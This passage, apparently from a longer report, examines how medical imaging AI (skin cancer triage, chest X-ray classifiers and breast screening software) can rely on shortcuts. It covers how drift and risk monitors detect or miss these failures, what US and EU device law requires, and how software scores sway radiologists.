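Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* gives results for December 2023 to November 2025. DERM's sensitivity was 98% for all skin cancers and 97% for melanoma, where the target was 95%. It missed about 57 of the 1,889 melanomas. When it ruled out melanoma, it was right 99.9% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because melanoma is uncommon among these patients. If 2% of lesions were melanomas, software that called every lesion harmless would be right 98% of the time.

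Stanciuc describes a better comparison, from a 2024 report by the consultancy Edge Health. At similar rates of disease, dermatologists seeing patients in person were right 98.9% of the time when they ruled out melanoma, compared with 99.8% for DERM.

Surveillance of this kind measures whether DERM's answers are right, not what it bases them on. That is enough to detect a shortcut that starts to fail, provided the missed cancers are later found. Thomas and colleagues counted a discharged lesion as missed if it returned within six months and proved to be cancer. That count would leave out a melanoma that grew slowly or a patient who moved away. Hospitals that drop the second read save dermatologists' time but lose the only routine check on the patients DERM discharges.

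### What US law requires

Under US law, the manufacturer of a medical device must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, or sufficiently similar to one already on the market.

Innolitics' *DEN230008* (2024) summarises the authorisation of DermaSensor, which helps doctors decide whom to refer to a dermatologist. In a study of 1,579 lesions, its sensitivity was 95.5% and its specificity 20.7%, so it flagged about four fifths of the harmless lesions. That might be tolerable in a device that informs a doctor's decision, but software that discharged patients by itself would save little work at that rate.

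Labelling can include instructions for when a device cannot evaluate a lesion. Innolitics also reproduces the indications for MelaFind, an earlier device, which limit it to pigmented lesions between 2 and 22 millimetres wide, without scars or broken skin. Under these indications, the doctor should carefully reconsider a biopsy if MelaFind cannot evaluate a lesion. But the FDA regulates manufacturers, and US law generally leaves doctors free to use a device outside its labelling, so a doctor may ignore an instruction not to photograph ink even though the manufacturer must include it.

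Manufacturers can improve a model after authorisation without a new application for every change. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. A plan could cover retraining a skin classifier on more photographs of harmless moles with ink. The manufacturer would need to report test results separately for photographs with and without ink, because the overall AUC could rise even if the network came to rely more on ink.

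DERM's change of version in Britain was not made under such a plan, and it shows how much an update can alter a model's performance. At the larger trust, the share of benign lesions that it correctly cleared rose from 49.4% to 73.4%, and its sensitivity for cancer rose from 96.0% to 98.9%. But its combined sensitivity for cancer, precancerous lesions and other lesions that needed referral fell from 93.4% to 87.4%. The two versions assessed different patients, so some of the difference may not be due to the software.

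After a device goes on sale, US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA can order further studies of some devices. Thomas and colleagues point out that neither the FDA nor its British counterpart specifies which data to collect, how often, or how to analyse them. Injury reports are a poor way to discover a shortcut, because a needless biopsy will rarely lead to a report, and a missed melanoma may surface much later, when nobody connects it with a photograph.

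### What EU law requires

European device law is stricter about warnings. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and last through information for users. For ink marks, that order favours retraining the model, then filtering the photographs, and only then relying on a warning in the manual. Manufacturers must also consider misuse that they can reasonably foresee. They can easily foresee that people will photograph a mole with a coin beside it, because a national association of dermatologists recommends doing so.

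The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent body's assessment before sale. DERM would count as high-risk where it is used in the EU. A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, and the manufacturer must state its accuracy in the instructions. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings, and backup plans can help with this. The manufacturer must check its data for biases likely to affect health or safety, and monitor the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

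Hospitals must also follow the instructions, monitor the system and, where they control the inputs, make sure those inputs suit the system's purpose. For skin software, this would legally require hospitals to follow the rule about ink, which US device law does not do.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, but the 2027 date stands unless such an amendment takes effect.

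Neither US device law nor the AI Act requires a model to be right for the right reasons. The AI Act comes closer because it requires manufacturers to look for harmful biases in their data, which may lead them to find the ink. It also requires robustness, and a model that fails whenever ink appears is hard to call robust. But a manufacturer could still get approval for a model that uses ink, much as the conditional view would allow, by showing that the model is accurate within its intended use and that the remaining risk is under control.

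Someone who takes the strict view can object that the approval is only as reliable as the test photographs. If those come from the same clinics as the training photographs, they may also have ink beside the melanomas. The model would then pass with a higher sensitivity than any clinic could achieve while following the manufacturer's instructions.

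## Chest X-ray monitors: what an alarm does and does not show

Approval tests measure a model's accuracy before hospitals start using it, so they can't show whether a shortcut stops working afterwards. Shift monitors are the obvious way to find out, and most of them look for changes in the images. These changes can occur without any loss of accuracy, and accuracy can also fall while the images look much as they did before.

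### How a monitor turns images into an alarm

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested several monitors on chest X-rays. Their main one worked in four steps.

1. The researchers chose 2,000 X-rays to represent normal conditions. Each test compared 200 of these with 200 new ones.
2. They reduced each X-ray to a short summary. A diagnostic network converts an image into a list of internal numbers, called its representation, before it computes an answer. These networks used 1,024 numbers, which the monitor condensed into the 64 combinations that varied most among the reference images. Other versions of the monitor summarised the pixels or the network's outputs instead.
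3. They measured the distance between the two batches of summaries.
4. They set off an alarm if the distance was too large to be a plausible result of chance.

The distance in step 3 was the maximum mean discrepancy. It applies a fixed set of functions to every summary, averages the results within each batch, and compares the averages:

distance² = ‖average of φ(x) in the reference batch − average of φ(y) in the new batch‖².

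Here φ(x) is the list of function values for the summary x. The functions are needed because two different batches can have the same average. For example, if each summary is a single number, a reference batch of −1 and 1 and a new batch of 0 and 0 both have an average of 0. If φ includes squaring, the averages of the squares differ, at 1 for the reference batch and 0 for the new one.

Two batches from the same source differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the researchers mixed the 400 X-rays, split them at random into two groups of 200, and measured the distance again. They did this 999 times. If b of the random splits gave a distance at least as large as the one between the original batches, the p-value was (1 + b)/1,000, and a value below 0.05 counted as an alarm. With b = 19, for example, the p-value is 0.02.

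On unchanged images, this monitor raised false alarms in one or two tests out of 30, close to the expected 5%. At a 5% rate, a hospital that tests every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²), if the tests are independent. An alarm threshold of 0.001 would lower that chance to 5%, but a true alarm would then require a larger change or more images.

Collecting more images takes time. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) added male patients to the new batch. With 500 images in each batch, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once the added men made up 40% of the new batch. Their dataset contains about 131 X-rays for each day it covers, so 4,000 would take about a month to collect. A hospital that takes a tenth as many X-rays would need about ten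 months.

### COVID-19 reaches an Ontario hospital system

Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a group of three hospital sites in Mississauga, Ontario. A neural network was used to detect 14 findings in each X-ray. Their monitor combined 512 numbers describing each image with the network's 14 outputs, and compared batches of 500 X-rays taken at least a month apart.

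In March 2020 the X-rays changed in ways obvious to radiologists. A patchy haze in both lungs, previously uncommon, became frequent, and fewer people came in with other illnesses. The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each after a delay. Meanwhile the network's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed.

The network may still have been working well and the alarm may have been harmless, but the average AUC is weak evidence for this. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUC did not measure how well the network handled the new disease. Averages can also hide larger changes in individual findings, as happened when the researchers altered the mix of hospital sites and the averaged scores changed by less than 3%. The "correct" answers came from software that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and that software might itself have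 become less accurate as the reports changed.

Checking a sample of cases by hand avoids that last problem, but the sample may not match the hospital's current patients. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital that checks alerts for 90 men and 10 women every month. If 7 of the men's alerts and 2 of the women's are wrong, the error rate is 9%. Suppose the hospital's patients then become 90% women. The true rate rises to about 19%, but a sample of 90 men and 10 women still gives 9%. (The paper puts the two rates at 9.8% and 23%, which do not match its counts.) A monitor on the incoming data could alert the hospital to the shift so that it can change its sample.

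The monitor was also more sensitive to changes in some age groups than in others. With batches of 4,000, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. A hospital that relied on this monitor might learn late, or not at all, about a change that mainly affected older people.

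Alarms sometimes coincide with lost accuracy. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a network that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. Its monitor detected a sudden switch to another manufacturer's X-ray machines, and the network's AUC was lower on the new images. Monitors are probably best suited to events like this, because a change of machine alters every image at once.

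### A change that no output registers

Badea and colleagues wanted to know whether an alarm could occur when a model was certain to be unaffected. They found a way to guarantee this using the last layer of the network, which computes each output as a weighted sum of the internal numbers. With h for the internal numbers, W for the weights and b for a constant, the outputs are

z = Wh + b.

If a change δ to the representation h satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so the outputs stay the same. For a simple example, if an output is the sum of two internal numbers, adding 3 to one and subtracting 3 from the other changes the representation but not the output.

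The researchers used two public networks with 18 outputs each. Seven of those outputs had weights of practically zero, so their values were the same for every patient and monitoring them would have provided no information. The other 11 left 1,013 independent directions in which the 1,024 internal numbers could move without affecting any output. The researchers moved these internal representations along such directions by three different amounts in each network. The largest change in any output was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

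The representation monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did. Both were accurate for what they measured, but the representation monitor's alarms never coincided with worse diagnoses.

The representation monitor could also miss changes. It raised no alarm in six tests where the researchers moved the internal numbers in a direction outside the 64 combinations it tracked.

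The researchers then altered the X-rays themselves, using ten kinds of change, such as blur, noise, rotation and brightness, each at three strengths. Across both networks, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%. The higher rate does not make the representation monitor better. In a later experiment with two other networks, the researchers added a fixed amount to every output. The representation monitor missed all six of these changes, while the output monitor caught the four largest, which also made the predictions worse.

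### Which signals predicted harm

An alarm is more useful to a hospital if it indicates how much damage to expect. Badea and colleagues mainly measured damage with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 if the patient has the condition, 0 if not). They fitted a simple formula to predict the damage from the size of a monitoring signal, then tested it on a kind of image change and a network that they had not used in the fitting. They compared it with a baseline that ignored the signal and always predicted the average damage from the other kinds of change.

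The table shows each signal's prediction error divided by the baseline's, so values below 1 are better than the baseline.

| Signal | Error in predicting damage to the Brier score | Error in predicting damage to the AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the average predicted probability | 0.46 | 1.63 |
| Change in the average raw output | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Distance between representations | 1.11 | 0.57 |

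The order reverses between the columns, partly because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, while the Brier score depends on the probabilities. A hospital that uses the model to decide who is seen first needs the ranking to be right, but one that acts on a fixed threshold also needs the probabilities to be right, so the two would need different monitors. The Brier results are more reliable because the researchers planned that comparison in advance and added the AUC comparison later.

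The study has serious limits, most of which the researchers state. The two main networks had AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714 on the X-rays used in the study, both below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set beforehand. Their plan did not provide for this, so they kept the networks and narrowed their claims. The result about unchanged outputs follows from algebra and does not depend on how good a network is. It also held for the two other networks, whose AUCs were 0.765 and 0.772. The rankings in the table are less secure. The image changes were artificial, and the researchers did not measure how long an alarm would take to go off.

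The study also did not test the most important failure for a model that uses chest drains as a shortcut. All 30 conditions changed how the images looked without changing which patients had the disease.

Badea and colleagues recommend that staff check the scanners, image processing and source of the images if only the representation has changed. They recommend sending cases to a doctor, recalibrating the model or going back to an earlier version only if there is more evidence, such as a matching change in the outputs or confirmed diagnoses that show more errors.

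### When the cue looks normal

Suppose the mix of incoming images stays exactly the same, but the relationship between a cue in them and the correct answer changes. Anything computed from the images alone, including the model's outputs, then has the same distribution as before. A test comparing old and new batches will raise alarms only at its false-alarm rate, and collecting more images won't help. No monitor can detect this pure form of concept shift without the correct answers.

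Chest drains are a slightly easier case, because a collapsed lung leaves its own marks on the X-ray. If drains and collapses stop occurring together, the combinations in the images change even when the totals do not. Still, there may be little to detect. In Kina and Petersen's test images, 50% of the patients had a drain and 50% had a collapsed lung, both in the half where drain and diagnosis agreed and in the half where they disagreed. Yet the ordinary network was almost perfect on the first half and worse than guessing on the second.

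A monitor that counted only drains or only collapses would show no difference between those halves. The network's outputs would probably look similar too, with high scores for about half the patients, because it was mostly responding to drains. A representation monitor might do better, since the network's internal numbers also held some information about the lungs. But Kina and Petersen did not test a monitor, and the shift they built was far more extreme than is likely in a hospital.

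A hospital can monitor how often collapsed lungs and chest drains appear together, but only if it already suspects that its detector relies on drains. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays (2020)* describes a system that detects both collapsed lungs and drains in the image, while a language program checks whether the radiologist's report mentions a collapse. It was designed to find patients whom radiologists had missed by looking for an apparent collapse with no drain and no mention in the report. The same system could track what share of reported collapses have a drain. In the invented detector from the first section, that share is q, and its fall from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the detector's sensitivity.

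### Unfamiliar images that contain the shortcut

Some safeguards check each image separately and reject any that looks unlike the training data. Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish such checks from monitoring for drift. A drift alarm may mean that the hospital should retrain or withdraw the model, whereas one odd image only means that the model should not be trusted on that image.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested this kind of rejection on networks that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary bird photographs passed. They also showed the networks pictures of land and water without birds, all of which the networks should have rejected.

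The share of empty scenes that passed rose from 60% when the background carried no information about the bird in training to 74% when it matched the bird 90% of the time. The size of that increase is uncertain because results varied a lot between training runs, but pictures of house numbers showed the same trend, rising from 15% to 44%. The networks also labelled 94% of the empty water scenes "waterbird", which suggests that the background was the reason.

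Better detection methods helped much less with empty scenes than with unrelated pictures. One method measures how far the numbers a model computes for an image lie from those for the training classes. When birds matched their backgrounds 70% of the time, it missed 0.8% of the unrelated pictures but 69% of the empty scenes. A developer who tested it only on unrelated pictures would think the problem was nearly solved.

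Ming and colleagues also prove that a shortcut can produce any level of confidence. In their model, a network's score is the sum of a part from the real features and a part from the shortcut. If an image contains no real features and both answers are equally common, the probability the network gives to one answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

where s is the shortcut's part of the score. With s = 3, the network is 95% confident in an image that contains nothing relevant. The proof shows that such images can exist, but doesn't show how often they turn up.

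None of these experiments used X-rays. The medical equivalent might be an X-ray of a patient who has a drain and a lung disease absent from the training data. If the result also holds for X-rays, a detector of unfamiliar images would often classify that image as familiar because of the drain.

### Tracking mistakes instead of images

A change in images is an unreliable sign of harm, so a hospital may do better to count the model's mistakes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give a way to do this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. The method requires the correct answers for at least some cases, though they can arrive late.

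The method puts an upper bound on the model's error rate in its original tests and a lower bound on its error rate in use. It raises an alarm when

lower bound in use > upper bound in the original tests + tolerance.

The tolerance is the extra error the hospital is willing to accept. Suppose a model made errors in 10% of its original tests, the upper bound on its original error rate is 12.5%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The hospital gets an alarm once it can be confident that the current error rate is above 17.5%. A new scanner that doesn't affect accuracy shouldn't trigger an alarm. The method can also catch a change in what a shortcut predicts, even if every image looks normal.

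It also deals with repeated testing. An ordinary confidence bound is designed for one look at the data. When the researchers simulated a bound meant to fail 10% of the time, it did so if checked once, but failed much more often if recalculated as data came in. Their method uses bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

People can misjudge which changes to an image will make a network less accurate. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits by blurring them, drawing zigzags over them or moving the digit within the frame. Moving the digit arguably troubles a human reader least, but it was the only change that consistently raised the network's error rate enough to trigger an alarm.

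One version of the method, for conditions that keep changing, tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a rise in errors after a long good period. Suppose a model has made 10% errors over 1,000 cases and the rate then jumps to 30%. After n more cases, the average is (100 + 0.3n)/(1,000 + n), which passes 15% only when n exceeds 333. After 10,000 good cases, n would have to exceed 3,333. Statistical uncertainty would add further delay. The researchers point out that a hospital can start a new test at every step and act on the first alarm from any of them. This gives old cases less weight, but false alarms will eventually occur.

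Small increases in error take longer to detect than large ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences (2023)* finds that, for its method, the expected detection delay is inversely related to the increase in error. So a shortcut that fails gradually could cause harm for a long time before the alarm goes off.

Correct answers are expensive, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements a few of them with a second model's provisional answers for the unchecked cases. The method uses the checked cases to correct the second model's bias. Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the second on 20% of unchecked cases. On the checked cases, it disagrees with the second 18% of the time but is wrong 22% of the time. The deployed model's estimated error rate is then 20 + (22 −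 18) = 24%.

In a test on everyday photographs with increasing noise, the researchers had one correct answer for every 15 unchecked images. The error rate passed the acceptable limit at step 600. A method that combined the correct answers with the unchecked images raised an alarm at about step 760, a modest gain over the method that used only the correct answers, which raised one at about step 800. A method that used no correct answers never raised an alarm. The researchers had allowed a fairly generous 25% chance of a false alarm. If the second model relied on the same shortcut as the first, the two would tend to make the same mistakes. The correction would still keep the estimate unbiased, but the unchecked cases would add little information.

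### What a late alarm costs

The hypothetical drain detector from the first section finds 86% of collapsed lungs when 80% of those patients have a drain, and 59% when only 20% do. At a hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day, 10 of which show a collapsed lung, a drop from 80% to 20% would raise the number of missed cases from 1.4 to 4.1 a day. This is 2.7 more a day, or about 38 over a fortnight.

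The next table shows the consequences of waiting for a full batch of new images, assuming that the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the batch is complete and staff respond at once.

| Images in the batch | Days to collect | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|
| 200, as in Badea and colleagues' tests | 2 | 5 |
| 500, as in Kore and colleagues' COVID-19 test | 5 | 14 |
| 4,000, as in Kore and colleagues' other tests | 40 | 108 |

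The total understates the harm to the patients who most need the detector. The detector misses one untreated patient a day before the change and four a day afterwards, or 42 more over a fortnight. It also misses slightly fewer treated patients (0.1 a day instead of 0.4), which partly offsets the increase in the total but has little benefit.

Counting mistakes can reveal a change quickly if the hospital soon learns the right diagnosis. Suppose the hospital raises an alarm when the detector has missed at least 7 of the last 20 collapsed lungs. The chance of that in any group of 20 is about 1.5% before the change and 78% after it. At 10 cases a day, 20 cases take two days to collect. But if radiologists independently check only one X-ray in twenty, collecting 20 cases takes 40 days, and the detector makes 108 extra misses in the meantime. Checking only the X-rays that the detector flags would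 be worse still, because it would find none of the misses.

The number of these patients who come to harm depends on the fallback. If a radiologist reads every X-ray promptly and without relying on the detector, a late alarm may do little harm. It could do much more if the detector's output sets the order in which the radiologist reads the X-rays. Waiting two days for data would be too slow in a car or an aircraft.

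In this example, though, the hospital could have known about the problem from the first day, without a monitor, by testing the detector separately on untreated patients. The detector misses half of these patients both before and after the change, which affects only the mix of patients.

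## Breast screening software whose scores move with the machine

Software used in breast screening has more safeguards around it than software used in most hospital work. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), women return for another about two years later, and programmes can use cancer registries to find the cancers that screening missed. One product has also been tested in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. The weakness of such software is that its scores depend partly on which machine took the scan.

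Researchers in north-east Scotland ran a commercial product called Mia on stored mammograms from 55,916 women. Mia scores each woman from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling her for more tests if her score reaches a threshold. At the manufacturer's preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the radiologists had recalled 5.0%. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but the threshold was too low for that clinic's machines.

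The manufacturer then supplied a threshold fitted to the clinic, but Mia's recall rate still jumped on four of the five machines, at different times. The image files showed that each jump coincided with an update to the X-ray machine's software. Mia would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women a month before the update and between 24% and 39% after it. The radiologists' recall rate hardly changed, and nobody had altered Mia. With separate thresholds for scans from before and after the update, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women in the test data and found 277 of the 303 cancers. The first radiologist to read the scans had recalled 5.4% and found 261 of the cancers.

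The update changed Mia's scores although it has nothing to do with cancer, but this does not prove that Mia uses a shortcut. The scores may have changed because the images were unfamiliar, not because Mia had learned to associate a certain look with cancer. Images do differ visibly between manufacturers. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* shows examples from four makers that range from sharp to soft. Whatever the mechanism, something other than the breast was affecting who would be recalled.

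### Correcting the scores without knowing who has cancer

A clinic can set a new threshold after each update, but it may not know for months which women had cancer. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposes a correction that needs no diagnoses. Acquisition shift is a change in how the images are made, such as a new scanner or new processing software. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, which makes Mia, but they tested a simpler network they had trained themselves.

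The correction has three steps.

1. Collect the network's scores for a reference group, in this case 3,221 women scanned on a Hologic machine, and for a group scanned on the new machine.
2. For each score from the new machine, find the share of that machine's scans that score lower. Then find the reference score that has the same share below it.
3. Replace each later score from the new machine with the matching reference score.

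With F for the share of scans that score below a given value, a score s becomes

corrected score = F_reference⁻¹(F_new(s)).

Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and 10% of the reference scans score above it. If 10% of the new machine's scans score above 0.55, the correction changes 0.55 to 0.30, and the software flags 10% of the scans from each machine.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on scans from three other manufacturers. The network's AUC held up on all of them, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted. On the IMS Giotto machine, sensitivity and specificity added up to 129.5% before the correction and 165.1% after it (guessing would give 100%). On the Siemens and GE machines, the correction restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms but did not make the network more accurate overall. The total stayed at about 160% on the Siemens machine and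 164% on the GE machine.

Scans from 250 women on the new machine were enough. The researchers also simulated a software update by sharpening the images. This disrupted the balance at once, but a correction based on the previous two weeks of scores soon restored it.

The correction never changes the order of the scores, so it cannot help if the new images make the software worse at telling cancers from healthy breasts. It may make that failure harder to notice, because the share of flagged scans will look normal again.

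The correction can also mislead if cancer is more common among the women on the new machine. In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 women in the reference group have cancer. The software flags 100 of the 1,000, including 9 of those 10. The hospital installs an identical machine in a clinic for women who have found a lump, where 100 in 1,000 have cancer. Without the correction, the software would flag about 173 women per 1,000 in this clinic and find 90 of the 100 cancers. The correction treats the extra high scores as a fault of the machine and brings the number flagged back to 100. If the scores of healthy women and of women with cancer each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the software now finds only about 75 of the cancers.

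In ordinary screening the danger is much smaller, because nearly all the scores come from healthy women. If the cancer rate in the same example rose from 1% to 2%, sensitivity would fall only from 90% to about 89%. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so staff can look into it. If the hospital knows how common cancer is in the new group, it can choose a reference group with the same rate.

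### One reader or two

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the Swedish MASAI trial of software that is used to decide how many radiologists read a scan. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with Transpara, which scores each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to switch the marks on only at the end of their own reading. The 0.7% of scans that the software failed to score went through the usual reading.

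*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

| | With Transpara | Two radiologists, no software |
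|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) also reports 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial set out to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and narrowly did so. This is good evidence that the new arrangement is not much worse on this measure, but only weak evidence that it is better.

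The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the Transpara group, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, in which case those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which is reassuring, but only later screening rounds can show how many of the 65 were cancers found earlier and how many would never have caused harm.

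### Referring the uncertain scans

Another arrangement is selective prediction, which can backfire when a model relies on a shortcut such as chest drains. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues simulated selective prediction on past scans from the German screening programme. Vara, which develops breast screening software, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

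The system labels a scan normal if its score is below a lower threshold and suspicious if its score is above an upper one. A radiologist reads the scans in between without seeing the software's output. The table gives the results for 82,851 scans from two sites that supplied no training data.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
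| Software, with uncertain scans referred | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The software was worse than a radiologist overall but better on the scans it was sure about, so combining the two beat either alone. The software also correctly dismissed 63% of the scans as normal. Leibig and colleagues then did the kind of subgroup check that would have exposed the problem with chest drains. They grouped women by breast density, tumour size, screening site and machine maker, and sensitivity did not fall significantly in any group.

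The researchers used the two outside sites partly to test whether the software had learned shortcuts specific to the six original sites. The result is good evidence that it had not, though the test would not have detected a shortcut common to all eight sites.

The simulation included only cancers that the screening programme had found, so it cannot show what the software would do with cancers that both radiologists missed. It also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident decision. In practice, they would see a report already filled in as normal and could change it.

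This arrangement is more vulnerable to a change of machine than MASAI's. If a new machine lowers the scores, some cancers that used to fall in the uncertain range will drop below the lower threshold, and the software will label their scans normal. In the German programme a second radiologist would still read these scans. But Leibig and colleagues also raise the possibility of both readers using the system, in which case a cancer could be missed without any radiologist doing more than approving a normal report. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a similar Norwegian proposal, which would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

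### Whether the radiologist is an independent check

A radiologist who knows the software's score may not catch its mistakes. By design, radiologists in MASAI could see the score from the start. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should recall fewer healthy women if they know that cancer is rare among low-scoring scans, and should look harder at scans they know are high-risk.

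That makes sense as long as the score is right. If a machine wrongly lowers the score of a scan with cancer, the scan loses its second reader, and the remaining reader has been told to expect no cancer. Suppose each radiologist working alone misses 20% of cancers and their mistakes are independent, so two together miss 4%. If a falsely low score raises the remaining radiologist's miss rate to 30%, the chance of missing these women's cancers rises from 4% to 30%. Real radiologists tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so a second reader helps less than this, but a falsely low score would still weaken both safeguards.

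Strong experimental evidence shows that a wrong suggestion can sway radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists graded how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions from a supposed AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
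|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Five radiology societies cite this result in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* as evidence that over-reliance on software can weaken human oversight. The experiment probably overstates the danger in a clinic, because the researchers planted the errors, no patient was at risk, and a slightly wrong grade does not necessarily change whether a woman is recalled.

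Experience seems to protect people better in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, and the software sometimes pointed to one that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as clear without the software, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear both times. The experiment was small and tested false alarms, whereas the main worry in screening is false reassurance.

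The MASAI radiologists did not follow the software blindly. Their instructions were to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of these women. But dismissing a high score is easier than overruling a low one, because the software has already marked the place to look and the radiologist only has to judge it, whereas to overrule a low score she has to notice something that nobody has pointed out.

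A programme can keep the human check more independent by changing when radiologists see the software's result. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, summarised in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing that result. A scan with a high enough score then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Leibig and colleagues' system would likewise warn a radiologist about a suspicious scan only after she had called it normal. In both designs, the software can flag a scan without first discouraging the radiologist from doing so. The drawback of the ScreenTrustCAD design is that two people still have to read every scan.

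Hiding the score doesn't remove every influence on the radiologist. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that when scans are sorted by risk, a radiologist may unconsciously change how readily she recalls women, because her batch contains more cancers than usual.

### What the safety depends on

The MASAI result does not depend on knowing what Transpara responds to. The trial measured what happened to women when radiologists used the software, so its results include the effects of any overtrust. Nobody had such evidence for the pneumonia networks. For someone who holds the conditional view, MASAI is close to the best possible evidence because it tested the software, the readers and the machines together.

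A supporter of the strict view can answer that a trial's average may hide a group for whom the software works badly. One MASAI result worth watching is that radiologists using Transpara found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, while those without it found 40. The difference could easily be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no sign of the software giving these cancers low scores. The trial also did not record race or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether the software works equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

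The next screening round may catch a missed cancer, but it is a weak fallback. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, and one could go untreated for up to two years. If the woman then returns to the same machine and software, whatever lowered her score the first time may lower it again.

Counting interval cancers is a slow way to detect a fault. A programme that screens 25,000 women a year would expect about 39 interval cancers among them at MASAI's rate. If a machine update raised the rate by half, there would be about 58. That is enough to notice, but the programme would not have the full count until two years after it screened the last of those women.

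The share of scans with high scores gives a much earlier warning. A screening programme sees a similar mix of women each month, so a sudden change in that share probably comes from the equipment. The jumps in Scotland would have been obvious within weeks to anyone tracking it. Even MASAI shows why programmes should track this share. The manufacturer had set Transpara to give about a tenth of scans a score of 10, but only 7.2% got one, so about 1,500 fewer women than planned had a second reader. MASAI achieved its good results with that lower share, and they do not show what effect a further fall would have.

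### From one manufacturer's machines to another's

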